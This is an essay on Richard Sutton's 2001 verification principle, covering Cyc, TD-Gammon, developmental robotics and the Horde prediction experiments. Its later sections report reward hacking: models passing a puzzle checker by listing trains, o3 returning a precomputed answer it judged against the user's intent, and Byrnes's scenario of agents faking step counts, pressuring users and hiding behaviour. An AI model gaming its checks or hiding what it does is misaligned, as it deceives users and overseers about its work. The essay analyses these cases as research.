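# Richard Sutton's 2001 essay "What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence"

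## What the essay argues, and the AI it was written against

*What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* is a three-paragraph essay that the computer scientist Richard Sutton posted online on 12 November 2001. Sutton complains that AI systems cannot grow very large because people have to keep the systems' knowledge correct. He proposed a remedy, the verification principle, three days later in the second of two companion notes. Readers are more likely to know his later complaint about the field, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which he argued that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run.

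In 2001 Sutton was working at AT&T Labs in New Jersey and was already a leading figure in reinforcement learning. He had earned his doctorate in 1984 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst under Andrew Barto, and the two published a textbook on the subject in 1998. They shared the 2024 Turing Award.

Reinforcement learning starts from an agent, a program or robot that senses its surroundings and acts on them. As it acts, the agent receives rewards, numbers that measure how well things are going. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, without having to be shown the right action. The strong chess programs of the period relied on search instead. They examined possible moves, the replies to those moves, and so on for as many steps as time allowed, then picked the move that led to the best position they could find. In a hand-built knowledge base, people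 write facts and rules in a formal language, and a separate program called an inference engine combines them to draw conclusions. Sutton mainly had this last kind of system in mind as the one to avoid, though this isn't clear from the essay, which names no systems.

### The three paragraphs

Sutton opens by accusing the field of AI of neglecting its essential objective, which is to hand responsibility for a system's decisions and organisation to the system itself. The field instead applauds complex systems that work because their designers had some insight into one particular problem. Sutton does not dispute that this can be good engineering, but he argues that in AI it matters how people made the system. His reason is practical, since a system that relies too heavily on manual tuning cannot scale past "what can be held in the heads of a few programmers".

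He then apologises for making so broad a charge and broadens it further. He supposes that everyone in AI wants systems that can take in large amounts of knowledge about the world, such as how to move around, what a bagel looks like, and that people have feet. Knowing these things means being able to combine them flexibly to achieve whatever goals the system has. A hungry AI might combine its bagel recogniser with its knowledge of movement to go over to the bagel and eat it. Sutton calls this a cartoon view of AI, but it does exclude a program that excels only at the one task its designers built it for, because the knowledge has to serve uses that nobody planned.

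In the last paragraph, Sutton asks whether people or the machine should correct a large body of knowledge, some of which will be wrong. He expects general agreement that the machine should do as much of this as possible. But it is hard to see how it could, and easier for people to fix the knowledge themselves. "This is where we are today", he writes, and the essay ends there. It doesn't mention reinforcement learning or include a verification principle.

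In "Verification", a note of 14 November, Sutton (2001) adds that the system will need tests of its own knowledge, separate from the routines by which it acts, and he names the sort of AI he opposes. His note of 15 November, "Verification, The Key to AI" (also circulated as "Self-Verification, The Key to AI"), turns this requirement into a general principle about what an AI system can know.

The essay argues that a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge, that some of it will be wrong, and that as long as people do the correcting, the system cannot know more than people can maintain. The last step is doubtful. No single person understands the whole of a modern operating system or has read all of a large encyclopedia, but teams maintain both by dividing the work. Sutton's limit holds only if an AI's knowledge is hard to divide in this way, and the essay gives no reason to think it is. Sutton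 gives one in his note of 15 November, where he says that people have to catch unforeseen interactions as well as plain errors, so whoever changes one piece must understand many others. From this he draws the motto "Never program anything bigger than your head".

Whether he was right depends, then, on what happens when a large team tries.

### Cyc

In the note of 14 November, Sutton calls "database AI" the antithesis of his own approach. This is his name for projects in which people enter and maintain a large store of facts. The best known was Cyc, created by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, whose team had been working on it for 17 years.

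Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium of technology companies in Austin, Texas, in reaction to expert systems, programs that contained specialists' rules for a narrow field and failed outside it. In *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, the Los Angeles Times reporter Hiltzik (2001) repeats the example of a program with information about human diseases that, when asked what is wrong with a rusting car, is likely to answer "measles". Lenat thought such programs lacked the common sense of an eight-year-old, and he proposed to enter it by hand.

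*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes how the team entered knowledge into the system. They took an encyclopedia article, entered its facts, and then entered what its author had assumed any reader would know. The first article was three sentences on coke, the fuel. It stated that coke is hard, grey and porous, and that it is the residue of heating coal without air. The unstated facts included that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, and that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the ingredients. The team also moved each fact up to the most general concept it fitted, so that they would have less to enter for the next fuel. They estimated that encyclopedias contain about 400 types of article, and they planned for the work to take ten years.

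An inference engine then has to draw conclusions from such entries. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus give the example of working out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The engine assumes that the person is not smiling, then combines rules, such as that people love their children and that people smile when something makes them happy, until it reaches a contradiction. It therefore concludes that the person is smiling. Because each rule holds only by default, this is a strong argument but not a proof.

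Cyc's knowledge base grew slowly at first and then much faster. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the team had put in a person-century of work and entered about a million axioms. Five months before Sutton's essay, Hiltzik reported 1.4 million assertions, 500 person-years, $50 million and a staff of 65, about 20 of them philosophers. Lenat and Marcus report tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years as of 2023.

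Cyc survived as a business. Cycorp, which took over the project in the mid-1990s, drew about half its revenue from US government agencies, and MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) describes it as profitable and free of debt. Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, who used the system, told the magazine that Cyc's knowledge was neither perfect nor comprehensive but was broader than anything else available. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) covers something like a commercial launch by a new company, Lucid, which was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. This work was useful but far from what Lenat had set out to build. He died in 2023. In *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, Liu puts its total cost at $200 million for 30 million rules and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

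### Lenat's defence

Lenat wrote in 1995 that his team had reluctantly entered facts by hand, because they thought a program could not learn common sense from text by itself. It would have to understand the text first, and that requires the common sense it was supposed to learn. His example is "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the police. He thought statistics about which words occur together would not be enough to work out who "they" are, though anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators can tell at once. He argued that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows, so somebody has to supply the first million facts. He called this "priming the pump", and he expected machine learning to add more facts from the mid-1990s.

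Sutton is a little unfair to Lenat when he writes that the database approach "embraces" human maintenance, since Lenat put up with it as a stage. Both men wanted a machine that would extend its own knowledge, but they disagreed about what had to come first.

Lenat also had a partial answer to another complaint in the note, that more cases fall outside any fixed scheme of categories than fit within it. Cyc's entries hold by default and within a stated context, so the system can contain both the fact that Dracula is a vampire and the fact that vampires do not exist. But people must write and maintain every context and exception, and Lenat and Marcus count about 10,000 named contexts.

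By 2023 the defence of Cyc had shifted towards trust. Language models, neural networks that learn by predicting human-written text, were producing fluent falsehoods. Lenat and Marcus contrasted them with Cyc, where a person had checked each axiom before it went in, and the program could show every step of its reasoning and the origin of every fact it used. They also argued that text omits what everybody knows, since nobody bothers to write that people believe cats can breathe. They conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that its English was worse than ChatGPT's, and that it was often too slow. They proposed a hybrid in which a language model would generate possible new entries, and Cyc would test them against its existing store and help to catch the model's fabrications.

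Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees "wholeheartedly" with the premise behind all this, that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, and treats how to encode and use it as the open question. Sutton's bagel cartoon starts from much the same premise. He also wanted systems that know a great deal, but he disagreed about who should keep that knowledge correct.

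### How far Cyc bears Sutton out

The best evidence for Sutton is that the handover never happened. Lenat had expected it in the mid-1990s. In April 2002 he forecast that Cyc would know 100 million things within five years, about as many as a typical person, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Firm aims to ‘computerize’ common sense* (2002). Three years later he told MIT Technology Review that a Cyc able to underlie countless other programs could easily take another two decades. When Lenat and Marcus described the procedure in 2023, people were still checking every axiom by hand, although software tools sped up the process.

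Their paper also gives Sutton strong evidence on the doubtful step in his argument, whether a bigger team can maintain a bigger store of knowledge. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell, not just output per person, because the work lost coherence and the reporting chains grew longer.

Cyc's staff also had to tune its reasoning by hand. The general method of inference was far too slow on a store of this size, so they wrote special-purpose reasoners, 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a new application, they asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. In a footnote, Lenat admits that the general theorem prover, the engine's last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row over decades before the staff noticed and switched it off. A central part of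 the system had stopped contributing anything, and it took a person to discover this, which is very close to what Sutton complains of in his first paragraph.

One of Cyc's tools warned the staff whenever a new entry seemed to contradict an old one, and they then worked out the context in which each held. But the tool tested only for consistency, and a false entry can be consistent with all the others. For example, Lenat and Marcus would have a worker enter that a horse's head is about a tenth the size of its body. If that figure were wrong and no other entry bore on it, the tool would give no warning, and Cyc could not check the figure by observing horses.

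One part of the record goes against Sutton. Between 2001 and Liu's count the store grew about twentyfold, on roughly four times the labour. Human maintenance plainly did not cap Cyc at what a few programmers can hold in their heads, and as a prediction about sheer size the essay was wrong. A defender of Sutton would say that size is a poor measure of working knowledge, and Lenat himself called the exact number of assertions unimportant. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt once asked Cyc whether people can run, and the system got tied up searching its own store. "Cyc didn't know what it knew", he told Hiltzik. (Cycorp's programmers later told him that they had fixed the flaw.)

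It is harder to say that human maintenance caused Cyc to fail. Lenat told MIT Technology Review that perhaps half of the company's funding pushed the project in the direction it needed to go, so funding is another possible explanation. A third is the choice of a logic as expressive as English, which made general inference hopelessly slow no matter who kept the facts correct. Cycorp's secrecy, which Liu also blames, makes it difficult for an outsider to weigh these explanations. Nobody built a second Cyc that could check its entries against the world for comparison, so Cyc's history can establish at most that Sutton described the burden of maintenance correctly.

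## The verification principle and the objections to it

Sutton's verification principle, as he states it in the note of 15 November, is that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge "only to the extent that it ...".

The first essay prepares the reader for "maintain". Some knowledge is wrong from the start and some goes out of date, and somebody or something has to notice. "Create" goes further. People can put a fact into a system that has no way of checking it, as Cyc's staff did millions of times, but then the people have created the knowledge. A system that adds to its own knowledge needs a way to check its guesses so that it can throw out the bad ones. "To the extent" makes the principle a matter of degree, so a system may check some of what it knows and depend on people for the rest. "Itself" rules out a person who watches the system and corrects it. Sutton doesn't say whether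 it also rules out asking a person or looking something up.

On its own, the principle is close to a truism, since a system does not itself maintain what people maintain for it. The principle matters because of Sutton's further claim that relying on people for maintenance keeps a system small.

### A statement, a routine and a verifier

In the note of 14 November, Sutton considers the statement "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor". It is short, and a robot can use it in planning as it stands. To find out whether it is true, the robot needs a routine that ties the words to sensing and acting. It has to find the stairs, go down them, open doors, and cope with a closed stairway or somebody coming the other way. The robot also needs a verifier, a test of whether it has reached the lunchroom, because even a complete routine would not show whether the statement was right.

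Sutton complained that the robots of 2001 typically had the routines but lacked the verifiers. Such a robot picks out doorways with its camera and steers by them, so its knowledge of doorways is grounded, meaning tied to its own sensing and acting. But if it cannot get through something it took for a doorway, it does not count the failure against its doorway recogniser, and it will repeat the mistake unless a person steps in.

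A detector that responds to how chairs look has the same weakness, because people have to tell the robot which things were chairs. But a robot that can try to sit, and can measure whether it succeeded, can improve the detector on its own. It learns to recognise things it can sit on, so Sutton calls the result a "sittable thing" recogniser. The test changes the concept a little, since a low wall would pass and a chair with a broken leg would fail. That change is harmless if the robot only needs a seat, but less so if it has to list furniture.

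Sutton thinks adding a verifier is a fairly small step once a robot has the routine, but he acknowledges that adding a statement alone is incomparably easier than giving a system the means to check it.

### Levels of verification

A system can check its knowledge at one level but rely on unchecked knowledge at another. Sutton's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Many early chess programs used hand-written rules for what kind of move to make in each kind of position. There were too many kinds of position to cover, and the rules interfered with one another more as programmers added to them. Deep Blue relied on search instead, so it could work out for itself which move to choose. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it rated the positions where the search stopped with a scoring function that people had tuned. It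 never assessed that function. If the function overrated some kind of position, the search would favour moves that led to it.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, learned its scoring function from play. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how he had a neural network play both sides of the board. The network estimated the likely outcome of every legal move and picked the best. It then compared its estimate for the current position with its estimate one turn later, and adjusted its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to bring the first closer to the second:

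w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here Y(t) is the estimate at turn t, and α is a small constant that sets the size of the correction. ∇Y(k) measures how strongly each weight affected the estimate at turn k. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, makes the correction weaker for earlier turns. Suppose the network gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning and, a turn later, 50 per cent. It then lowers its estimate for positions like the first, and usually makes a smaller correction for the positions before that. At the end of the game the actual result replaces the next estimate, so the network's errors cannot keep reinforcing each other.

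The network began with random weights, and its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of turns. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. The versions that came close to the best human players also received the features Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon. One of these lost a 40-game session against former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. People also supplied the rules of the game and the formula for deciding when to double the stakes.

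Supplying the rules does no harm in backgammon, since a programmer can state exactly what each move does to the board. For most planning programs in 2001, programmers treated the rest of the world the same way, entering the outcomes of actions by hand and assuming they were accurate. Sutton asks whether Leslie will be in her office if he takes the bagel there, and how long it will take him to drive to work. No programmer can enter lasting answers to such questions, yet knowledge of this kind may be most of what an AI system needs.

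### The argument in steps

Sutton does not set out his argument in numbered premises, but his three pieces of November 2001 support this reconstruction:

1. A large body of knowledge will contain errors.
2. People can monitor and understand only a limited amount of knowledge.
3. So a system whose knowledge grows past that limit must correct its own errors.
4. To correct its errors, a system needs verifiers.

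Sutton (2001) states the first premise outright in the 12 November essay, and it is hard to dispute. Even entries that were correct when made may now be wrong, for example if Leslie has changed her hours. Cycorp's trouble with larger teams supports the second premise, although the size of Cyc's knowledge base suggests that the limit is higher than Sutton supposed.

The third step follows only if the errors matter. An encyclopedia can contain hundreds of mistakes and still be useful, because a wrong date in one article does not damage the next. Sutton would reply that an AI combines its pieces of knowledge, so a mistake in one causes trouble elsewhere. This seems right for the flexible system he has in mind, though how much trouble depends on how the system combines them.

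Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step, because it isn't obvious what should count as a verifier, even though the step looks almost true by definition.

### Stoytchev's stricter version

Alexander Stoytchev, a roboticist at Iowa State University, interpreted the verification principle strictly and made it the basis of developmental robotics, a field whose researchers want robots to acquire abilities gradually through contact with the world, much as infants do. In *Some Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics*, Stoytchev (2009) complains that programmers build in assumptions that a robot cannot test. For example, they usually treat a short reading on a distance sensor as an obstacle, so an outdoor robot with a laser range finder cannot tell grass from steel rods. He would have the robot drive slowly into the object to see whether it gives way.

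Stoytchev treats four further principles as consequences of Sutton's verification principle. A robot needs a body, because it cannot verify anything without acting. What it learns depends on its own sensors and history, so two robots may represent the same object differently. Verification must end in pairs of actions and observed outcomes that the robot can reproduce. The robot should also explore the most verifiable parts of its surroundings first, starting with its own body, and move on once it can predict them perfectly. For this last idea, he draws on an experiment in which 16-week-old infants watched an on-screen face that moved when they kicked. They paid more attention when the face did not respond immediately.

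Stoytchev also reduced the principle to a stricter motto, "No verification, no learning", which does not allow for degrees as Sutton's wording does. In *Five Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics* (2006), he concluded that an AI system should not attempt to learn a concept that it cannot verify. In 2009 he kept the motto but concluded only that people should not hand-code such a concept.

Stoytchev traces the principle to the logical positivists, philosophers of the 1930s who held that a statement about the world is meaningless if experience cannot bear on it. One of them, A. J. Ayer, called a statement strongly verifiable if experience could establish it conclusively, and weakly verifiable if experience could make it probable. Stoytchev quotes Ayer but defines the terms differently. For him, strong verification means carrying out the test, and weak verification means having the senses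 and abilities to carry it out if necessary. In either sense, a blind person can verify that an object is soft but not that it is red.

Ayer was more lenient than Stoytchev. In another passage that Stoytchev quotes, Ayer counts among "significant propositions", those that have meaning, some that we cannot check in practice because nobody can get into position to make the observations. Under Stoytchev's motto, a robot that cannot make the observations is not allowed to learn such propositions.

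### Knowledge at second hand

Sutton gives "Springfield is the capital of Illinois" as an example of the static facts that people enter into databases. It is hard to see how a robot could check this the way it checks a chair. It could travel to Springfield and find a large domed building, but to learn that the state's government is based there, it would have to read a sign or ask somebody, which means taking a person's word again. People also rely on others' word for much of what they know, including their own dates of birth. If step 4 requires a first-hand test for every item, it excludes much of the knowledge a useful AI would need.

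Stoytchev answers that a learner may rely on others' experience because weak verification is enough. This works for the claim that a museum closes on Mondays, which a robot could check, but not for a date of birth, since nobody can go back and watch the birth. Blind people also know that stop signs are red, and can use the fact when they describe one to a child, so the motto is too strong.

A better reply is that a system can check its sources. If a reference book has been right about the roads a robot has driven, the robot has some reason to trust it about capitals too. The robot can also act on the fact, for instance by writing to the governor's office in Springfield and seeing whether anyone answers. Neither check is conclusive, and a book may be reliable about roads but not about capitals, but Sutton's phrase "to the extent" allows partial checks. Using the reference book also does not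 bring back the burden Sutton wanted to remove, because its editors keep it correct for all their readers and their work does not grow with the robot's store of knowledge.

This reply requires reading "itself" loosely enough to include a system that depends on checking done by others, provided that the system works out whom to trust. On a stricter reading, the principle is false. Cyc also relied on people for its facts, but it had no experience of its own by which to judge them.

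### One failed test, many suspects

In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine objected to the positivists' criterion on the grounds that statements can be tested against experience only together, not one at a time. Suppose that Sutton's robot goes down one floor and its verifier reports no lunchroom. The statement about the lunchroom may be false, but the robot may also have miscounted the floors, or its lunchroom recogniser may have failed because somebody moved the tables. The robot can keep its belief about the lunchroom, the floor count or the recogniser if it gives up one of the others.

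This objection is to a theory of meaning, so it mostly doesn't apply to Sutton. He is concerned with who keeps knowledge correct, and a statement can be meaningful even if nobody checks it. He does write that a system's tests specify what a statement "really means in detail", which is a claim about meaning like the positivists', but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Quine's point is still a problem for step 4, because a verifier can detect that something is wrong without identifying what. Sutton stresses that pieces of knowledge interact in ways people do not foresee, but he gives no reason to think a machine could trace the fault more easily than people can.

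A machine might not need to identify which of its beliefs is wrong. When TD-Gammon makes a bad estimate, Tesauro's rule slightly changes all the weights, each according to its influence on the estimates, rather than looking for the one at fault. A single game often leads to the wrong corrections, because a good move can lose to a lucky throw of the dice, but these mistakes largely cancel out over 200,000 games. Stoytchev similarly wants a robot to reproduce an outcome several times before relying on it. Repetition is a good reply to the objection when tests are quick and easy to run, as in simulated backgammon, but a robot cannot climb the stairs 200,000 times to find out which of its beliefs about a building is wrong.

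### When the test is wrong

A verifier can also be faulty. Stoytchev saw that checking every check would never end, so he requires only that a robot can reproduce the outcome, but a faulty test can give the same wrong answer every time.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. An automatic checker tested whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passed the check without giving a general rule. On 1,000 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini never passed the checker with such a shortcut at its low reasoning setting, but it did so 32 times at the medium setting and more than 80 times at the high one.

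Helff and colleagues renamed the trains to catch these answers, because only a real rule, not a list of trains, still works after the names change. They then trained two copies of a small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding one for passing the original checker and the other for passing the check with renamed trains. With the original checker, the model's reward kept rising after about 250 training steps while its score on renamed trains levelled off. This gap did not appear with the new checker. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model, but the two runs differed only in the checker, so the original checker almost certainly caused the cheating.

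Sutton can accept this result, because he says verification is necessary for knowledge, not that any test is enough. But he also hoped to relieve people of a burden, and here people found and fixed the fault in the checker. His best reply is that a system needs fewer tests than facts. Renaming the trains was a single idea that worked for all 1,000 puzzles, and one test of whether something can be sat on works for every chair in a building. It is unclear whether the same holds for knowledge in general, and Sutton's own remarks about how complex it is to verify even a simple statement count against him.

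Sutton wrote that an AI that can assess itself may be able to make the necessary modifications, but a correct self-assessment may not be enough either. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, describes how OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a fast program, wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. o3 had cheated even though it could assess its plan, at least when asked.

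### Handing over responsibility

Faulty tests matter more as agents become more capable. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Sutton and the reinforcement-learning researcher David Silver predict that agents will learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the user's feedback would correct the reward over time.

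Steven Byrnes, who works on giving AI systems the aims their designers intend, thinks this plan will fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) points out that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Feedback would not solve the problem, because the agent could also pressure the user into giving good feedback. At present, when an agent misbehaves, programmers switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, and he thought companies would soon correct o3's cheating this way. He argues that it stops working once an agent plans well enough to foresee the intervention and hide its behavior.

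Byrnes's thought experiments about future agents do not prove that every reward of this kind must fail. He thinks a safe one probably exists, though nobody has found one. But his worry requires only a very capable planner and a slightly wrong reward, and the train puzzles show how easily such an error can occur.

If a system takes over its own decisions and organisation, as Sutton wants, it will come to know more than people can monitor. Byrnes thinks that is when people will most need to monitor it. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) adds that self-checking misses the errors a model makes consistently. It also argues that even if an AI could check its outputs perfectly, high-stakes fields would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. Premise 2 makes this hard for a whole store of knowledge, though a doctor might still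 understand enough of it to take responsibility for one treatment.

Sutton's argument does not require him to give the AI control over everything. Its premises are all about knowledge, so they support letting a robot correct its own map of the building but give no reason to let it decide where to go. People who make that decision themselves still have to check whether the robot is doing as they asked, and they would be unwise to rely only on tests that the robot runs on itself.

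## Knowledge as predictions that experience can check

Sutton wrote in November 2001 that it was hard to see how a machine could keep its own knowledge correct, but he had already been working on an answer for more than a year. In his March 2000 note "Mind Is About Conditional Predictions", he proposed that much if not most of our knowledge consists of predictions about what would happen if we behaved in a certain way. Each prediction includes the state in which it is made, a way of behaving (a policy), and an outcome that ends it. For example, a prediction of how long it takes to drive to work is made at home, assumes that one drives there, and ends on arrival.

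In Sutton's main example, someone who goes to the street corner at 12:00 knows that a bus will come within the hour, but not when. He would have the prediction end when the bus arrives, and predict that the time will then be 1:00 or earlier. One could instead give the bus a one-in-six chance of coming in each ten-minute slot. But a program that treats the slots as independent will put the chance of no bus at (5/6)^6, or about one in three, and at 12:50 it will still give the bus only a one-in-six chance of coming by 1:00. Sutton admits that a more complicated table of probabilities could fix this, but his version expresses only what the person at the corner knows.

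The system can check such a prediction without human judgment by following the policy from the starting state until the outcome occurs, then comparing the result with its prediction. Anyone else who followed the same policy could make the same comparison. A bare database entry, such as "birds have wings", comes with no such procedure.

Checking predictions against experience is harder than Sutton makes it sound. One wait at the corner can refute the claim that a bus always comes within the hour, but testing whether a drive takes 20 minutes on average requires many drives from nearly the same state. A robot in a busy building may never be in quite the same state twice. Some policies are also unsafe for a robot to run, such as driving off the top of the stairs to test whether it would fall.

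In "Subjective Knowledge", a note of April 2001, Sutton adds that an AI should ultimately express all its knowledge in terms of its own sensations and actions. If a person feels a room get hot but the thermometer shows no change, we would usually say that the room did not really get hot. Sutton treats the feeling as the data, and the room and the thermometer as part of a hypothesis that explains it. He calls the physical world the best hypothesis we have, and does not deny that it exists. He starts from sensation because a system can always compare its predictions with its own sensations. Expressing knowledge this way makes it hard to share between robots with different sensors. He accepts that the programme may be impossible, but thinks somebody should try it.

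### Options and general value functions

Reinforcement-learning researchers already used the term "option" for a policy together with a condition for ending it. Sutton had developed the idea with Doina Precup and Satinder Singh in a 1999 paper. Examples of options include walking until one reaches the lunchroom and following a wall until it ends.

An option does not specify what one wants to predict about it, which might be the time it takes, the battery power it uses, or whether Leslie will be there at the end. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, added this with the general value function. An ordinary value function gives the reward that an agent can expect in future. The general version does the same for any signal one chooses:

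q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) = E[r(S(t+1)) + r(S(t+2)) + … + r(S(T)) + z(S(T))]

The agent starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows the policy π until the prediction ends at time T. E is the average over everything that might happen along the way. The function r gives the signal to add up at each step, and z gives a final amount that depends on the state in which the prediction ends. When the agent reaches a state S, the prediction continues with probability γ(S) and otherwise ends. The agent need not stop when the prediction does. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a racer's spouse may want to predict when the racer will be home for dinner, which has nothing to do with when the race ends.

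In this form, the bus prediction ends when the bus arrives or at 1:00, whichever comes first. If r is 0 throughout, and z is 1 if the bus has come and 0 if it has not, the value is the probability that the bus comes within the hour.

### Correcting a prediction before the outcome

A system could wait for the outcome and then correct its prediction. Temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon, starts sooner. In backgammon only the final result counted, but here the system must add the signal from each step to its next prediction. For a fixed policy, with v(S) as the current estimate in state S and S′ as the state one step later, the temporal-difference error is

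δ = r(S′) + γ(S′) v(S′) + (1 − γ(S′)) z(S′) − v(S)

and the system changes v(S) by α times δ, where α is the step size.

Suppose a robot predicts how many minutes it will take to reach the lunchroom. The signal r is 1 for each minute, z is 0, and γ is 1 until the robot arrives, when it drops to 0. At its starting point, the robot predicts 5 minutes. After 1 minute it finds the stairs closed and predicts 7 more. The error is 1 + 7 − 5 = 3. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the starting point rises from 5 to 5.3.

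The robot makes this correction before it reaches the lunchroom. It is checking one prediction against another, so if the 7 is wrong, the first estimate may have moved in the wrong direction. The final check comes only when the robot arrives. If it predicts 2 more minutes at the lunchroom corridor and arrives after 1, the error is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which doesn't depend on any later prediction. Over many trips, corrections like this spread back along the route to the starting point.

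The estimate may still be wrong on any particular day. If the trip takes 5 minutes when the stairs are open and 8 when they are closed, and they are closed one day in three, the first estimate will settle around 6 minutes, which is the correct average but not the length of any actual trip. To do better, the robot needs some feature of its starting state that distinguishes the two kinds of day, such as a maintenance notice, and it can't tell from the error which feature to look for.

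### Horde and nexting

Sutton and his colleagues later tested these ideas on the Critterbot, a three-wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields, nearby objects and the state of its own motors. Their program, Horde, consists of many small learners called demons, each of which learns one general value function.

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but it needs to know about many. Horde's demons therefore learn off-policy, which means they can learn about one policy while the robot follows another. Each demon learns from the short stretches in which the robot happens to act as the demon's policy would. In one experiment, Sutton and colleagues had the robot spin at random while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor's reading. All eight came close to the best possible performance within 100,000 steps, or just under three hours. A single demon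 needed about 25,000 steps when the robot followed that demon's policy, so learning eight skills together took only four times as long as learning one.

Another experiment bears more directly on Sutton's 2001 complaint. A demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning on carpet. The researchers then held the robot in the air, and later put it on a wooden floor. Each change made the old prediction wrong, and each time the demon adjusted it from experience, without anyone entering a new stopping time. The robot maintained this tiny piece of knowledge itself.

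Horde could run thousands of demons in real time on a laptop, but the detailed tests of accuracy used one demon at a time. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) tested many predictions together. "Nexting" is a psychologist's word for the way people and animals constantly predict what they will sense next, such as the next note of a melody. The Critterbot followed the walls of a two-metre pen with a lamp at one side, completing a lap about every 40 seconds. It learned 2,160 predictions at once, covering its 53 sensor readings and 487 features computed from them, each at four time scales (roughly 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds). Updating all of them took 55 milliseconds, about half the time available in each step.

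Most of the improvement came within 30 minutes. The robot's predictions for a light sensor began to rise before the robot reached the lamp and to fall before it had passed. Modayil and colleagues also recorded over three hours of data and later calculated the best predictions that any weighting of the same features could have given. By the end of the run, the robot's light predictions were almost as accurate. This shows that the learning method worked well, but even the best predictions these features allowed contained errors. A later version of the study, described by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), raised the number of predictions to six thousand.

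This is a convincing demonstration that a robot can check thousands of beliefs without human help. But the beliefs were all about the robot's own sensors over the next few seconds, and White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) point out in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that they concerned only one policy. The robot kept its predictions correct, but people chose the policy, the features and the signals to predict.

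### From sensor readings to facts

One of Horde's demons learned to predict how long the robot had before it hit an obstacle, measured as the time until its front infrared sensor passed a fixed threshold. If the robot were in long grass, like the outdoor robot Stoytchev describes, the demon might predict the sensor reading perfectly while the robot wrongly classified the grass as an obstacle.

Sutton and colleagues suggest building more abstract concepts by letting one prediction refer to another. A demon could learn "near an obstacle" as the probability that the robot's bump sensor will give a high reading within a few seconds of random movement. This is a better concept than a threshold on one sensor because it concerns what would happen if the robot moved. A second demon could then predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle if it follows a wall to its end. But the second demon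 learns from the first one's estimate, so any error in that estimate carries over.

It is unclear how far this approach extends to more abstract knowledge. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions* (2021) lists statements that Cyc asked visitors to confirm, including "Most canes are heavier than most bed pillows" and "Most hominids are heavier than most lions", and concludes that Cyc lacked experience of the real world. A robot with an arm could turn the statement about canes into predictions about the effort of lifting things. The list also includes the statement that Frank Nelson appeared on "I Love Lucy". This could be translated into a prediction that anyone who watched the right episode would see his name in the credits, but the robot would then also need predictions that capture what an episode is, what a name is, and what it means for an actor to play a part. The predictions in the Critterbot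 experiments were all far less abstract than these.

Sutton claims that all knowledge of the world can be thought of as predictions of experience. In a later list of principles, he allows that the claim would still be interesting without the word "all", and this softer version seems much easier to defend. Predictions suit knowledge of how doors, stairs and buses behave, but they are an awkward way to record who appeared in a 1950s television programme. Knowledge of how things behave is also the knowledge that changes most often and so most needs maintenance.

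### Choosing what to predict

Any combination of a signal, a policy and an ending defines a prediction, so a robot could learn an unlimited number of them, most of them useless. Accuracy is a poor guide to which ones to keep, because a robot can predict with perfect accuracy that a broken sensor will keep reading zero. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski recommend looking at how a prediction is being learned, especially whether the features it relies on are relevant to it. This may help separate sound predictions from lucky ones, but a sound prediction can still be useless.

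Sutton's current answer is part of the Alberta Plan, which he set out in 2022 as twelve steps towards an agent that learns continually from its own experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, he says that the second half of the plan is about finding the right abstractions, and that people cannot choose these in advance because they depend on the world the agent is in.

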